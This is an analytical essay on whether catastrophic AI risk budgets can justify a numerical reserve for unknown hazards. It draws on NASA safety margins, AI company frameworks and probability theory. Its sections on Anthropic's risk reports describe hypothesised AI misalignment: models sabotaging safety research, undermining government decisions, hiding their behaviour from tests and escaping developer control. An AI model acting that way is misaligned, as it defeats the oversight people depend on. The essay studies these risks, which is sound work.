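# Can a Numerical Reserve for Unknown AI Hazards Be Justified?

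## What is a reserve for unknown hazards, and what would justify one?

A catastrophic risk budget is the total probability of disaster, per year or per system, that a regulator or developer will tolerate. The regulator or developer divides this total among the hazards that could cause the disaster. Older safety-critical industries already use numerical risk limits, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two. US aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, and the UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which extra safeguards are required. These thresholds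 don't include a probability of disaster that could be divided among hazards, so a risk budget for AI remains largely a proposal.

Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose *CENTRY*, a framework for monitoring AI systems in use. It sets one maximum risk for a system's datasets, one for its hardware and one for its models, and adds the three to get a total budget, B. The system passes if its overall risk, R, is no greater than B. R is expected harm, which weights each outcome by its severity, whereas a catastrophic risk budget counts only the probability of a disaster above some stated size. Banerjee and Raju call the three components a deliberately restricted first approximation and leave room for others, such as human oversight or interactions among several AI systems. But each new component has to be named, so a source of harm that nobody has named gets no share of B.

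A reserve is the part of a risk budget that its owner assigns to no identified hazard and holds back for unknown ones.

### An invented budget

The numbers in this example are invented. A regulator tolerates a 100 in a million chance per year of a catastrophe caused by AI. Its analysts have identified three hazards. They put an AI-assisted biological attack at 30 in a million, an AI-run attack on infrastructure at 20, and loss of human control over a system at 10. Known hazards therefore come to 60 in a million, which leaves 40. (Simple addition slightly overstates the chance of at least one disaster, but at probabilities this small the error is negligible.)

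The 40 becomes a reserve only when the regulator bars anyone from using it for a hazard on the list, which lowers the ceiling on known risk to 60. If the regulator would let the known hazards grow to 100 before objecting, the 40 is spare room for those hazards, and the unknown ones are allotted nothing, which is the implicit zero. A reserve of 20 would put the ceiling at 80. A reserve of either size restricts only the known hazards. If the unknown ones in fact carried a risk of 300 in a million, the system would exceed the target with the reserve untouched, and the accounts would not show it.

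Engineers at and around NASA have worked out the same subtraction for spacecraft. In *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) treat a spacecraft's actual risk as the risk from known scenarios plus the risk from "unknown and underappreciated" ones. They subtract a "safety performance margin", M, from the maximum tolerable risk, T, and the risk that analysts can quantify may not exceed the remainder, T − M. NASA's handbook on system safety calls the margin a "safety risk reserve".

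In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett express the margin as the ratio of the risk from unknown and underappreciated hazards to the risk estimated for known ones. If total risk may not exceed T, a margin ratio of r limits known risk to T / (1 + r). In the invented example, the reserve of 40 and the known risk of 60 give a ratio of two thirds. If the missing risk were as large as the listed risk, the ratio would be 1 and the ceiling would be 50, so the system's present known risk of 60 would be too high for it to operate. At a ratio of 4, the ceiling would be 20.

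A reserve also needs a rule for newly discovered hazards. In the scheme that Dezfuli and colleagues describe, new scenarios enter the quantified analysis, and if they push known risk over the limit, engineers must bring it back down. The overseers may relax the limit only if changes in the organisation or the programme justify a smaller margin. Suppose analysts in the invented case find a fourth hazard and put it at 15. Known risk rises to 75, and the developer must reduce it by 15. Drawing on the reserve of 40 instead would require a separate argument that less risk now remains undiscovered. The discovery is ambiguous evidence for this, because it removes one hazard from the unknown but may also mean that the original list was less complete than anyone thought. Dezfuli and colleagues expect the margin to shrink as flights and tests accumulate.

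Benjamin and colleagues point out that space, nuclear reactor and nuclear weapon programmes routinely require reserves for cost, schedule and mass but none for the probability of an accident, an omission they regard as hard to defend. They concede that managers can watch a cost overrun happen, whereas analysts have to infer the probability of losing a new system from models because nobody can observe it. A project manager therefore eventually learns whether a contingency fund was big enough, while someone who reserves a probability of 40 in a million for unknown hazards may never find out whether that was enough.

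### Three kinds of ignorance

An analyst can include a hazard in the budget and still be unsure what figure to give it. In the invented budget, the 30 in a million for biological attack might be a compromise among experts whose estimates run from 5 to 100. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has guidance for cases like this in reactor risk assessments. When an input is uncertain, such as the failure rate of a pump that has seldom failed, analysts describe it with a probability distribution and carry that distribution through the calculation. When experts disagree about which model to use, analysts check how much the result changes under each alternative.

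Underappreciated hazards are known hazards whose probability or severity an assessment greatly underestimates. The standard examples are the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that the O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold, and before the Columbia accident that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the engineers underestimated both dangers largely because earlier successes had made them overconfident and they had not properly validated their models.

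An unknown hazard is missing from a risk assessment because nobody has identified it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophic events into those nobody has imagined, those imagined but yet to occur, and those already observed. Only the unimagined events are unknown hazards. A biological catastrophe aided by AI would be unprecedented, but people have imagined it in detail, so analysts can include it in the assessment and debate the estimate.

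Unknown hazards are different from hazards that analysts deliberately leave out. A reactor's risk assessment may omit earthquakes because the plant has no seismic model, or omit a failure because no accepted method exists for analysing it. In such cases, the NRC wants analysts to extend the assessment or run a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing item cannot matter much. Analysts can do neither for an omission that nobody knows about, so the NRC's guidance relies on other methods for those, including safety margins.

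Strictly speaking, a reserve covers only unknown hazards. NASA's margin also covers underappreciated hazards, which matters to anyone hoping to borrow a figure from spaceflight. Benjamin and colleagues attribute both shuttle accidents to underappreciated hazards. The shuttle's technology was fairly mature, and its makers had tested the new features extensively before the first crewed flight, so few complete surprises remained. A ratio taken from the shuttle's history therefore mainly measures how badly people judged hazards they had already seen. The line between unknown and underappreciated hazards may be harder to draw for AI, because people have speculated about many possible harms, and whether a hazard counts as known can depend on who must have noticed it.

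A safety margin is any gap that a rule requires between the assessed risk and the limit, whatever uncertainty the gap is meant to cover. The margin in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is of this general kind. A reserve is a safety margin meant only for unknown hazards. If the same gap must also cover other uncertainties, less of it may be left for those hazards. In the invented example, suppose the assessed risk of 60 could easily turn out to be 90. If the regulator is counting on the gap of 40 to cover that error too, only 10 remains for hazards that nobody has thought of.

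An analyst using cautious estimates would instead replace each of the three known figures with a pessimistic one, and might arrive at 85 rather than 60. This makes the test stricter, and some of the resulting precautions may happen to protect against an unlisted hazard, but the amount of caution depends on how uncertain the listed hazards are. If the list were long and its hazards well understood, the analyst would add almost no caution, however much the list left out. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) make a related criticism of worst-case reasoning in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*: historically it has either pushed designers towards more margin than was optimal or missed problems that do not arise in the "worst" case.

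Some of this ignorance is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, defines it as the condition in which people cannot assign probabilities to imaginable outcomes. For example, they might know that a course of action could lead to several bad outcomes but know little or nothing about how probable each one is.

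Unknown hazards pose a further problem because the list of outcomes is itself incomplete. *‘We simply do not know’* calls this condition ignorance, meaning that people can specify neither the probability of the harm nor its nature. Carpenter and colleagues argue that frontier AI is in this position, and that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when the set of outcomes is indeterminate. Even a perfect method for assigning probabilities to the listed hazards would miss any hazard that isn't on the list. This explains why somebody would want a reserve, and also why any number for it is so hard to support.

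### Three senses of "justified"

Critics of a numerical reserve say that any figure is arbitrary and looks more exact or authoritative than the evidence can support. Defenders say that anyone who omits the reserve is treating unknown hazards as harmless.

Both sides have a reasonable starting point. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, accepts that the likelihood of an unprecedented catastrophe, such as runaway AI, is often difficult or impossible to quantify, but warns that ignoring such catastrophes could seriously skew an analysis. Benjamin and colleagues put the defenders' point in engineering terms, arguing that to apply no margin is "tantamount to assuming" that unknown and underappreciated risks are small compared with the known ones. How the dispute could be settled depends on what a justification has to achieve, and there are at least three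 possibilities.

One possible justification is that the number is a good estimate. Defending 40 in a million this way requires evidence that unknown hazards carry roughly that much risk. The ordinary method of listing scenarios and adding up their risks cannot provide that evidence. Youngblood and Dezfuli note that, by definition, such an analysis cannot quantify what it has failed to list. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from how often comparable systems have failed in ways their designers did not foresee.

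The number might instead be a useful rule even if it is a poor estimate. Risk targets in general are somewhat like this. Youngblood and Dezfuli concede that nobody can prove a new launch vehicle meets an ambitious target, because that would take a very large number of launches. They keep the targets anyway, because a target specifies how much risk a class of missions justifies, and developers can use it to judge how rigorous their analysis must be and how hard they need to work at reducing uncertainty. A reserve could be justified in the same way if holding back 40 leads to safer systems than holding back nothing.

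Whether it does depends on how developers meet the lower ceiling. Benjamin and colleagues observe that generic measures against known risks also reduce unknown ones. After Columbia, for example, NASA began photographing the shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the inspections could also reveal damage from micrometeoroids and orbital debris. A fix aimed at only one scenario has no such effect. By the same logic, an AI developer who cuts known risk from 80 to 60 by strengthening containment across the board probably gains some protection against unknown hazards too, while blocking a single listed misuse probably adds very little.

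An organisation can also get under a risk ceiling by lowering its estimate without reducing the risk. Youngblood and Dezfuli recall that when the NRC required US nuclear plants to examine themselves for vulnerabilities, it set no official target, yet most plants reported figures comfortably within the target they perceived. They don't accuse the plants of cheating, but they say that modelling effort tends to fall off once the answer looks good enough. A reserve that leaves less room for known risk could strengthen that tendency.

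A third kind of justification is procedural: a body with the authority to set the number did so openly, for recorded reasons that others can review and revise. NASA's scheme has a version of this. Dezfuli and colleagues make the organisation that builds the system responsible for showing that it meets the limit on known risk. The unit one level up must show that the limit leaves enough room for unknown and underappreciated risk, using historical data and information from the builder. The builder therefore does not choose its own margin, and under the same division of labour an AI developer would not set the size of its own reserve.

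A reserve can have one of these justifications and lack another. An agency could hold hearings, publish its reasons and settle on 40 when the true figure is 4 or 400, so that its number was properly adopted but a bad estimate. A lone analyst could find the right figure but have no authority to impose it. The critics' charge of arbitrariness is strongest against a reserve defended as an estimate. It is weaker against one openly presented as a rule or a decision, although an official 40 still conveys false precision if readers take it for a measurement. If the defenders' argument succeeds, it shows that zero is the wrong number but gives no reason to prefer 40 to 4.

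## How do current AI rules and company policies treat hazards nobody has identified?

None of the main AI rules and company policies sets a maximum total probability of catastrophe for a developer or includes a numerical reserve for unknown hazards. These include the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025. The nearest equivalents are a safety margin of unspecified size in the European code and a verbal rating that Anthropic has given to some unlisted scenarios.

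### The margin in the European code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in final form in July 2025, covers the most advanced models. It is part of a voluntary code that companies can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of populations or powerful decision-makers.

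Under Measure 4.1, a provider must explain in advance how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each identified risk, it normally defines tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It may build risk estimates into the tiers but doesn't have to. It then applies the tiers with a safety margin and decides whether each identified risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, Measure 4.2 bars the provider from going ahead with the model until it has dealt with the problem.

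The margin must be "appropriate" to the risk. It has to allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as a model that improves after its assessment, and for safeguards that somebody circumvents or switches off. It also has to allow for errors in the assessment. The Code's two examples are tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The Code gives no figure and no method for setting one, so the provider chooses the size of its own margin, unlike the builder of a spacecraft in NASA's scheme.

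In a hypothetical example of such a margin, a provider sets a tier at the point where a model can complete 50 of 100 expert laboratory tasks. After the provider's earlier assessments, users found better ways to prompt the models and raised their scores by about 10 tasks. The provider might therefore apply the tier's safeguards at 40. This is a sensible precaution, but the margin is a number of tasks, and the provider has no obvious way to convert it into a probability of catastrophe. The margin also covers only the risk that the laboratory tasks were designed to measure.

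The reference to historical accuracy could in principle extend the margin to unknown hazards. If past assessments had repeatedly missed hazards that later mattered, a provider would have reason to suspect that its latest one had too. NASA's engineers derive a margin ratio from this kind of evidence. But the provider applies the margin to the tiers of risks it has identified, and a hazard missing from the list has no tier. An allowance for unknown hazards would fit naturally only in the judgement about overall risk. The Code requires that judgement without explaining how to combine the separate risks, and Measure 3.4 lets providers express each one in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be added together to work out how much of a risk budget is left.

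Measure 7.2 requires the provider to report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report must justify the decision that the risks are acceptable, give details of the safety margins, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which the justification would fail. The AI Office normally receives the unredacted report by the time the model goes on the market. The provider has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders may never learn what margin a company used. Anthropic, which has signed the Code, describes no margin of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy and says it addresses additional regulatory requirements in separate documents.

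### Searching beyond the list

The four named risks are a minimum. Measure 2.1 also requires providers to draw up their own list, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. Providers must consider serious incidents, near misses, and warnings from the AI Office and its scientific panel. They then narrow the list by asking, among other things, whether a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact on the EU market.

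Testing can reveal further hazards. Measure 3.2 requires some open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Providers do this testing as part of analysing a risk they have already identified, although a tester studying cyberattacks may find a different hazard. Providers must keep monitoring the model after release, and they must update their report if an incident or a new finding suggests that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

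The chapter's preamble also invokes the precautionary principle, especially for risks that scientists don't yet have the data to assess fully. It draws the modest practical conclusion that providers should extrapolate from current trends in AI adoption and development when identifying risks.

These duties should reduce the number of unknown hazards. Once somebody finds a hazard and the provider judges it to be systemic, it goes on the list and the provider has to assess it. Until then, it affects the decision to release a model only if the provider chooses to allow for unknown hazards in the overall risk. The Code doesn't forbid such an allowance, which could be numerical, but it doesn't clearly require one.

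The experts who led the drafting also worried that regulators might miss new dangers. In a statement accompanying the final text, they wrote that AI Office staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to track the latest AI developments and consider what they meant for the office's work. They recommended a foresight unit to do this.

### California, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

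California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The law sets thresholds for the size of a disaster but no limit on its probability. An unforeseen route to a listed outcome might still count, because a hazard can be foreseeable even if the developer did not foresee it. A new kind of catastrophe would probably fall outside the definition.

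The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To join this list, a capability must create a risk of severe harm that is plausible, measurable, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or irremediable. A second list holds research categories, such as the ability to undermine safeguards, which don't yet meet those criteria but which OpenAI thinks could become dangerous. OpenAI can therefore list a partly understood hazard before anyone can measure it, but neither list can include a hazard nobody has identified. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic risk, but neither version assigns them a probability.

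The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around "critical capability levels" in areas that include biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company designs its tests to give an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. This safety margin, like the one in the invented laboratory example, protects against misjudging a capability that the company already knows to watch.

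### Anthropic's abandoned numbers and limits

Anthropic once set a numerical margin of this sort. The first version of its policy, in September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the models it was testing and the capability levels it considered dangerous, so that tests would give warning while a model still needed much more scaling to reach those levels. A year later, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page that the tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. The company could not confidently predict how much more scaling would take a model past the threshold, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It thought the resulting risk was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

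The October 2024 version replaced the figure with a requirement for informal estimates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, explains in its list of changes that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set a precise buffer. This is a discouraging precedent for a numerical reserve, because the sixfold buffer concerned known capabilities that Anthropic could test repeatedly, and the company still could not establish how large the buffer should be. However, the buffer was meant to be a measurement, so its failure is weaker evidence against a number that a regulator openly adopts as a rule.

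In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more fundamental commitment, which was to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argues that this commitment faced a collective action problem, because if a careful developer stopped to improve its safeguards while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

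The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that a developer of systems capable of sabotage make a strong argument that the systems will not irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet all such recommendations unilaterally. If it has a clear lead in building highly capable models, it promises to delay development, if necessary, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it promises to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

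This reasoning would apply equally to a numerical budget. A developer that kept its own risk under 100 in a million, with 40 held in reserve, would have no control over the risk its competitors created, and might increase the total risk by ceding the market to them. A reserve would therefore work best if a regulator imposed it on every frontier developer, and Anthropic itself says its recommendations would probably be best pursued through third-party oversight of all of them. But a company could also use this argument to justify almost any level of risk, provided it believed its rivals were worse. As a partial check, the policy still requires Anthropic to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also explicitly approve the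 risk report.

### The risks Anthropic assesses and those it leaves out

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover at least four threats: the production of known types of chemical or biological weapons, the production of novel ones, misaligned AI (AI that acts on aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research and development. It must also give the company's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess.

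Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". In setting priorities for sabotage by AI, Anthropic considered the role AI would play, how much damage could follow and how likely that was. It gave priority to forms of sabotage that could cause a very large increase in the probability of a global catastrophe, such as a proportional rise of 50% or more. It also judged the threat at least plausible once models were roughly as capable as its own research scientists, and expected work on sabotage to provide early experience with later problems. All of these considerations require someone to have described the hazard first.

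Anthropic says that the risks it leaves out matter too and points to its usage policy and other research. In the February summary, however, the company concludes from the low risk of each priority threat that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test for society. It gives no stated weight in that reasoning to catastrophes outside the four categories.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) goes further, at least for misalignment. It describes eight pathways to catastrophe, ranging from a model quietly doing poor work on safety research to a model undermining decisions inside a major government. It then divides the expected harm from misalignment into harm through those pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. The second category is a catch-all for scenarios the list omits, and Anthropic rates its risk as low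 under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient".

The support for that rating is thin. Anthropic essentially argues that it thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and that these were the pathways it found. Careful thought is some evidence that a list is fairly complete, but it would be much better evidence if the company could show how often equally careful lists had missed something important. The rating also applies only to misalignment, so it doesn't cover catastrophes with other causes.

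Much of the same report deals with what Anthropic calls "unknown" misalignment, meaning that a particular model might be misaligned without anybody having noticed. Misalignment itself is a hazard the company has already identified. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe form that shows up across a wide range of situations. It cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, and the results of its alignment tests. Much of this reasoning depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they are doing, since a clean test result would mean much less if they were. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, including a sudden change in capabilities with scale and models recognising tests more often than it believes.

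### How well the ratings have held up

Anthropic's policy page described the new risk reports as documents that "quantify risk", but their conclusions are in words. In February the company rated the risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible". By August it had raised the rating for the corresponding misalignment threat to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) linked the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers cannot tell from these ratings whether the company thought the probability had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

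According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon after disclosing a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic had missed the gap for eleven months. In a separate risk update on its Mythos Preview model, the company disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks at that level of capability, but said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

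The European code's phrase about historical accuracy seems to call for records like these. They support a substantial safety margin, because they show that a careful developer can misjudge its own safeguards. They are weaker support for a reserve in the strict sense, because Anthropic had identified biological weapons as a hazard long before it discovered the gap in its filters. It had misjudged how well it was protected. The shuttle accidents have the same limitation as evidence.

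METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research and development. METR also reviewed the August report's treatment of the same threat, this time with extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

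The review most relevant to unlisted pathways is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published that October. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during publication. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

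Jurkovic and colleagues also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A "low" rating is less reassuring if the company might have given the same rating to a more dangerous model.

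The reviewers' main reason for agreeing with Anthropic does, however, extend to pathways that nobody has listed. A model that cannot carry out a complex plan undetected will probably fail whether or not the plan is listed. For the models of July 2026, this supports a low rating on the catch-all category better than the company's confidence in its own list does. This argument will weaken as models become more capable, and Anthropic would then have to rely more on the monitoring that the reviewers doubted.

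## Can a hazard nobody has thought of be given a probability?

Turning a rating such as Anthropic's "low" into a share of a risk budget requires a probability for catastrophes that nobody has described. Economists, philosophers and statisticians have argued for about a century over whether such probabilities exist. A regulator can always choose a number, and theorists have worked out how to keep it consistent with the regulator's other beliefs, but evidence that favours one number over another is much harder to find.

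### Can every uncertainty be measured?

Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), thought a probability could be measured in two ways, from symmetry, as with the six faces of a fair die, or from a record of many similar cases. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but if the proportion is steady from year to year, he can treat breakage as an ordinary cost of production. Knight thought most important business decisions were too unlike one another to provide such a record. A manufacturer deciding whether to expand still forms an estimate, and may even judge how reliable it is, but can't measure a probability from similar cases.

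John Maynard Keynes reached a similar conclusion from logic in *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921. He regarded a probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. Sometimes the relation has a numerical value, sometimes people can say only that one conclusion is more probable than another, and sometimes they cannot compare the two at all. His example of the last case was a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. In 1937 he wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or of a given copper price twenty years ahead. He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as though they had done the calculation.

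Unknown hazards look like a clear case of the unmeasurable uncertainty that Knight and Keynes described. They have no symmetry from which to calculate a probability, and nobody can say which past cases an undescribed hazard resembles. On this view, a regulator could defend a reserve of 40 in a million as a rule but not as an estimate. Knight's account does leave one way to make an estimate. A count of the hazards overlooked in comparable technologies would give a probability of his second, measurable kind, although people could then dispute whether AI is comparable to those technologies.

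Frank Ramsey replied in "Truth and Probability" (1926) that he could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described. He proposed measuring belief by its effect on action. Someone who would pay at most 20 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains has a probability of about 0.2 for rain. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed the same idea and showed that people whose betting prices break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that if a person's preferences among actions satisfy certain consistency conditions, the person acts as if every event had a single definite probability.

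The price of a bet can express the probability of a hazard that nobody has described. Suppose analysts record today's list of hazards and sell a ticket that pays £1 million if, within a year, an AI system causes a catastrophe through a hazard not on the list. A buyer can understand the ticket without knowing what that hazard might be. If the probability is 40 in a million, the ticket is worth £40.

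It would be hard to learn much from the price anyone actually paid. Few people could say with confidence whether they would pay £40 or £4. Money might also be worth much less after a catastrophe, and the seller might not be around to pay, so a low price might not mean a low probability. A regulator's choice of a risk ceiling is no easier to interpret, because it depends on the cost of precautions and the benefits of the technology as well as the probability.

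Some choices fit no single probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think the probability of black is below one third. Yet they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think it is above one third. Savage's followers consider this pattern a mistake. Others think it is a reasonable response to ignorance and represent such beliefs with a set of probabilities.

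Someone with consistent preferences can still be badly informed. A regulator who put known hazards at 60 in a million, unknown ones at 40 and the total at 90 would be inconsistent, but could put the unknown hazards at 4 or 400 and be consistent as long as the total matched. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon complains that the rules of consistency allow a scientist to give a hypothesis a very low probability because of a hangover or a lovers' quarrel. He wants investigators to ask instead how often hypotheses of that type have succeeded.

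Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage show how a regulator could have a probability for unknown hazards. Knight and Keynes would deny that this probability was measured. But the two camps are closer on a reserve than they first appear, because neither gives anyone other than the regulator a reason to accept the figure.

### An extra line on the list

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick tried to give the figure a better foundation. They were responding to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear power. The critics argued that the list of possible accidents is infinite and any analysis is finite, so even careful analysts would miss some accidents, and the public had reason to worry about those.

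Kaplan and Garrick began by defining risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x a measure of the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, ..., N.

They objected to the common definition of risk as probability multiplied by consequence, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal when their products are equal. They instead ordered the scenarios by severity and added up the probabilities from the worst scenario downwards. The resulting curve gives, for each amount of damage, the probability of at least that much. A catastrophic risk budget uses only the point on this curve where the damage becomes catastrophic.

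In a more advanced version of the definition, they separated probability from frequency. Frequency is how often a scenario would occur if people repeated the same course of action many times. Probability is a degree of confidence, which they calibrated with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person should have of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. Because analysts seldom know a scenario's true frequency, they should describe it with a curve that spreads their confidence over the possible values.

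Kaplan and Garrick gave the critics two answers. The first was that every alternative to nuclear power also has accidents that nobody has listed, so an incomplete list is not by itself a reason to choose one option over another. This is a good reply to anyone who treats incompleteness as a decisive objection to a new technology, but it doesn't show that the unlisted risks are equally large. They could be much larger for a new technology than for one with a long record.

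Familiarity can also mislead. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, gives the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative. Coal was the familiar fuel, but the country's decision-makers overlooked its great hazard because they were unaware of its effect on the climate. Likewise, a regulator who adds an allowance for unknown hazards to the risk of releasing an AI system should consider whether delay also has unlisted hazards.

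The second answer was that each scenario on the list is really a category, such as "pipe break", so analysts can add a category numbered N + 1 to hold all scenarios not otherwise listed. This makes the list logically complete. Kaplan and Garrick admitted that it might look like a trick, but thought it useful because it replaces an emotional question about what nobody has thought of with a quantitative one about what probability to give the residual category.

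Kaplan and Garrick proposed to answer this question as they would for any other category, by collecting the evidence and applying Bayes' theorem. The theorem combines a prior, which describes what analysts believed before seeing some evidence, with the likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence under each possible answer. The result is a revised belief, called the posterior. They observed that analysts always have one piece of evidence about category N + 1, which is that no scenario in it has happened yet.

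Kaplan and Garrick's framework can include the probability of unknown hazards, but it doesn't support the fixed total from which a regulator would hold back a reserve. They thought that no risk was acceptable in isolation. People should instead compare the costs, benefits and risks of all their options, and the acceptable risk is the one that comes with the best option.

### What five quiet years can show

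Kaplan and Garrick did not work out a figure for the extra category, but the calculation is short. Suppose that catastrophes from unlisted hazards strike independently at a constant average rate of λ per year. The probability of seeing none in T years is then e^(−λT). (T here is a length of time, not a limit on risk.)

The analyst also needs a prior for λ. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, a and b, and a density proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). Its mean is a/b. Roughly speaking, an analyst who uses it starts out as though they had already seen a events in b years. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

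λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × e^(−λT) = λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+T)λ).

The updated distribution is also a gamma distribution, with b + T in place of b, so the mean rate after T years without an event is a/(b + T).

Suppose two analysts have watched the same technology for five years without a catastrophe. One starts with a = 1 and b = 0, which treats every possible rate as equally plausible, and gets 1/(0 + 5), or 0.2 per year. The other starts with a = 1 and b = 10,000 and gets 1/10,005, or about 1 in 10,000 per year. Their estimates differ by a factor of about 2,000, even though they saw the same evidence.

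| Prior | Mean rate before any evidence | After 5 quiet years | After 50 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | undefined | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 |
| a = ½, b = 0 | undefined | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| a = 1, b = 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 105 | 1 in 150 |
| a = 1, b = 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,005 | 1 in 10,050 |

The prior determines the result. An analyst who starts with an estimate near 1 in 10,000 will still have one near that after fifty years without a catastrophe. The regulator could arrive at the invented reserve of 40 in a million by setting a at 1 and b at about 25,000, but that would assume the figure it is meant to justify.

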